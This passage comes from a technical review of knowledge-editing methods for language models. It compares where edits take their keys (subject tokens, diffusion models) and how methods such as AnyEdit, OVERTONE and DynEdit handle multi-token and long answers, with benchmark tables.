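Usually the two keys are similar and the mismatch is harmless. The exception is a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. That token can attend only to itself and has very unusual hidden states in these models. If the key without a prefix in the example above were $(0, 0.02)$, the denominator would be 0.02 instead of 2, and the same change in output would require an update 100 times as large. Such an update damages the model's processing of everything else.

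Using the averaged key throughout the formula prevents the huge update, but the edit is then barely triggered when the subject comes first in the prompt, because the trigger strength for $(0, 0.02)$ is only 0.02/2, or 1%. *The Fall of ROME* therefore also puts a short text before the prompt when testing the edit, so that the subject no longer comes first.

This problem also complicates tests of the first-token convention. Many factual prompts begin with the subject, so the first subject token is often also the first token of the input. If an edit that takes its key from that token fails, the cause may be the token's position rather than its lack of information about the rest of the name. Putting other text before every prompt would separate the two explanations.

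### Does the causal mask explain the last token's advantage?

Masked diffusion language models offer a way to test whether the last subject token supplies the best key only because it is the first position with access to the whole name. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and they generate an answer by starting with a row of mask tokens and replacing them over several steps. They have no causal mask, so "Eiffel" can attend to "Tower" and to the words after it. The last token should therefore lose its advantage in these models if this explanation is correct.

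Guo and colleagues compared three keys in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch. They used ROME's update rule and facts from the BAKE benchmark, which also tests each fact in reverse. They chose the position using 4,694 edits and then tested it once on 1,000 others. The table shows the results for those 1,000 edits in percent.

| Key from | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Reverse questions | Reverse yes/no questions |
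|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subject token | 97.5 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Mean over the subject | 97.9 | 75.4 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| Last subject token | 98.2 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 57.8 |

The last token scored best in every column, but by a large margin only on paraphrases. The causal mask therefore can't fully explain its advantage. Guo and colleagues suggest that later subject tokens collect more of the surrounding context, even though all positions have access to it, so an edit there would work for a wider range of wordings. They have not tested this directly.

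*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, from June 2026, found larger differences between positions. It used a version of MEMIT and measured how often the edited model generated the new answer.

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | First answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68% | 95% | 41% | 52% |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65% | 96% | 33% | 0% |
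| DiffuGPT-m | 62% | 91% | 65% | 25% |

The two studies report success rates of 97.5% and 62–68% for editing at the first subject token. They probably differ partly because Guo and colleagues only required the new answer to be more likely than the old one, which is easier than generating it. The comparison in the second table also somewhat favors the last subject token, because the researchers chose each model's layers while editing at that token and then used the same layers for the other positions.

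Diffusion models could also have inherited the pattern. DiffuLLaMA and DiffuGPT-m started from the weights of left-to-right models, as did Dream-7B, another model in both studies. They may still collect information at the end of a name even without the causal mask that made this necessary. Inheritance can't explain the results for LLaDA-8B, which never had a causal mask. But the two LLaDA models are only weak evidence of a general rule, because LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA-8B.

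The keys in LLaDA-8B differ from those in left-to-right models. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a left-to-right model's causal mask keeps the words "is in" out of the key, whereas LLaDA-8B's first attention layer brings them into the subject's hidden states. When Guo and colleagues let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation in that layer, 84% of the layer's causal effect remained, compared with 21% when the tokens could attend only to one another.

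An edit based on one wording might therefore fail on others. Multi-View Edit, a method from Guo and colleagues, computes the key and the value from many versions of a statement, some with parts of the relation hidden. On CounterFact, this raised accuracy on paraphrases from 53.7% to 67.9% in LLaDA-8B and from 72.1% to 99.2% in Dream-7B.

The improvement on paraphrases seems to come mainly from a better value, although they attribute it to an edit that covers more of the keys for the same fact. In their measurements on BAKE, the average trigger strength on paraphrases was 0.61 to 0.62 with or without the extra versions, while the edit's effect on the answer more than doubled when they were added.

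The key does matter for reverse questions. After an edit to "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a reverse question gives Rome and asks for the tower. An edit with only the subject's key left LLaDA-8B's accuracy on such questions at 22.5%, compared with 22.4% before editing. Adding a second key from the new object raised accuracy to 42.0%, and using many versions of the statement raised it to 63.2%. The trigger strength rose from 0.08 to 0.56 with the second key and to 0.61 with all versions. Choosing a different subject token couldn't produce these gains, because the question doesn't contain the subject.

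### Tracing and editing can favor different tokens

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit, but this left open whether it predicts the best token. Results from one model in the June 2026 study suggest it may not. In DiffuGPT-m, which has 355 million parameters, restoring hidden states had the strongest effect at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 91% at the last subject token. In the other five models in those experiments, the effect was strongest at the last subject token.

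A token that works well for tracing can work badly for editing, because editing also requires the token's key to stay the same when the question changes and to differ from the keys of other subjects. However, DiffuGPT-m is only one small model, and the layers for its edits were chosen using tests at the last token.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also compared tracing and editing across layers. In LLaDA-8B, the layers with strong tracing effects were almost exactly those where edits worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream-7B, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

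Hase and colleagues compared different facts at the same layer, while the newer study averaged over facts and then compared layers, so the high figure for LLaDA-8B doesn't contradict their findings. Tracing may therefore indicate a reasonable range of layers for a model without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

Deng and colleagues found that MEMIT's success hardly depended on which five neighboring layers they edited. They conclude that models store knowledge throughout the network. This doesn't follow, because an edit can add a new answer at a layer that played no part in storing the old one. Similarly, a successful edit at the last subject token shows that later layers can use a new fact written there, but it doesn't show that the model stored the old fact there.

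### New answers with several tokens

The new answer can also have several tokens, and a change at one subject token then has to produce all of them. This works well for short answers in left-to-right models, because the editing method optimizes each answer token with the correct earlier ones in place, and the model also generates each token after the earlier ones. If the edit makes "New" likely and "York" likely after "New", the model writes both.

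A diffusion model may fill in the tokens in a different order. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested 200 facts for each answer length. The table shows how often the edited models generated the full new answer.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
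| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% |

The researchers had optimized the value with the whole answer masked, but the model also passes through states where part of the answer is visible. To test whether this matters, they took edits after which the model predicted every answer token correctly from the fully masked state, then revealed one correct token. In LLaDA-8B, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33–53% of cases. The wrong answers often kept part of the correct one. For example, the model wrote "dance" instead of "trance", which is split into the tokens "tr" and "ance".

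Including partly revealed answers when optimizing the value raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA-8B and from 34% to 80% in Dream-7B. The corrected method also used more optimization steps, but extra steps alone raised LLaDA-8B's success only to 39%. The key and its position stayed the same, so these failures came largely from the value.

CounterFact was unlikely to reveal this weakness, because 98% of its new answers are single tokens under LLaDA's tokenizer. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an editor can replace "Paris" with "New York City".

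### Answers of more than 30 tokens

*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that MEMIT and its variant AlphaEdit, which is designed to better protect existing knowledge, got much worse at editing left-to-right models once the new answer exceeded 30 tokens. The paper gives two reasons. A long answer, such as a piece of code, usually has a low probability before the edit, so the edit has to raise it a great deal. The effect of changing one hidden state also fades as the model generates tokens further from it.

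AnyEdit divides the answer into chunks and gives each chunk its own edit. The first edit is at the last token of the question, and each later one is at the last token of the preceding chunk. For each chunk, the method finds a hidden state that makes the chunk likely, given the question and the earlier chunks, and then updates the weights to produce these states. Most keys therefore come from tokens of the answer rather than from the subject.

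The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on UnKEBench, a set of questions with long answers. ROUGE-L measures how much of the model's wording matches the intended answer in the same order.

| Method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No edit | 23.7 |
| ROME | 23.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.6 |
| MEMIT | 30.5 |
| AnyEdit | 93.0 |
| UnKE | 93.3 |
| AnyEdit, training a whole layer | 99.7 |

AnyEdit also stayed stable as answers grew longer, and adding it to existing editors increased the editing time by only about 25% on average.

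Jiang and colleagues attribute the older methods' failure to a barrier that any single-token edit faces. But in their own table, UnKE, which changes the state only at the last token of the question, scores slightly higher than the basic version of AnyEdit, so the barrier is at least not a low one. One vector can evidently control many tokens, as Morand and colleagues also showed for names using optimized input vectors. ROME and MEMIT may fail partly because their small MLP updates can't reliably produce the vector that a long answer needs.

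UnKE also gets worse beyond some length, so dividing the answer into chunks still helps. But division makes each edit depend on the previous ones. The key for the third chunk comes from the end of the second, so if the model has written the second chunk incorrectly, the third edit may not work properly. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DynEdit*, found that AnyEdit's errors increase toward the end of long answers.

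### Some answer tokens need more editing than others

Even in a short answer, the tokens usually need very different amounts of change. Suppose an editor wants a model to name Donald Trump as president, and the model gives "Donald" a probability of 0.01 and "Trump" after "Donald" a probability of 0.95. The usual training loss is the negative log probability of each token:

$$-\ln 0.01 - \ln 0.95 \approx 4.61 + 0.05$$

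The first token accounts for 99% of the loss. While the model learns "Donald", training also pushes "Trump" closer to certainty, although the probability of "Trump" needed almost no change.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, observed this pattern while editing Llama-2-7B with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. When about half of the tokens were already overfitted, others were still far from learned. The loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, such as who the president's wife is, fell at first but then rose well above its value before the edit. Uneven fitting coincided with this rise in loss but didn't necessarily cause it, because training on a single example can cause overfitting in other ways.

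Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token a softer target that mixes the correct token with the model's own current prediction:

$$\pi_{\text{target}} = \lambda\,\delta_{\text{correct}} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{model}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{correct}}$ puts all the probability on the correct token, $\pi_{\text{model}}$ is the model's prediction after removing very unlikely tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. If the mixture still favors a wrong token, OVERTONE uses the correct token alone. It stops training on a token once the model's prediction is close enough to the target for that token. ROME and MEMIT also optimize the probability of the complete new answer when they search for a value, so they could have the same problem, but the LoRA experiment doesn't test this.

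DynEdit, from October 2026, addresses the uneven difficulty of long answers. Before editing, it computes the entropy of the model's prediction at each answer token, which measures how uncertain the model is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$, given the correct earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens are harder to edit and more often carry content, such as names, while function words tend to have low entropy. DynEdit therefore places edits closer together in high-entropy passages and gives high-entropy tokens more weight in the objective.

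With MEMIT's update rule, DynEdit raised the BLEU score, another measure of matching wording, from 77.9 to 91.6 for Llama-3-8B on UnKEBench, and from 86.9 to 96.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Its advantage over AnyEdit was largest for the longest answers, reaching 23.9 points. On mathematical texts, ROUGE-L rose from 70.7 to 97.8 for Llama-3-8B. AnyEdit did slightly better on some measures, including ROUGE-L on paraphrased UnKEBench questions with Llama-3-8B (80.5 against 78.6).

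Entropy is a limited guide to editing because it doesn't depend on the new answer. If a model is almost certain that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, its entropy at that position is low, so DynEdit would give the new token "Rome" little extra weight, even though that token would need the most editing. The loss on each new token, which Liu and colleagues examined, would identify such cases. A method could combine it with entropy to decide where an answer needs the most editing.
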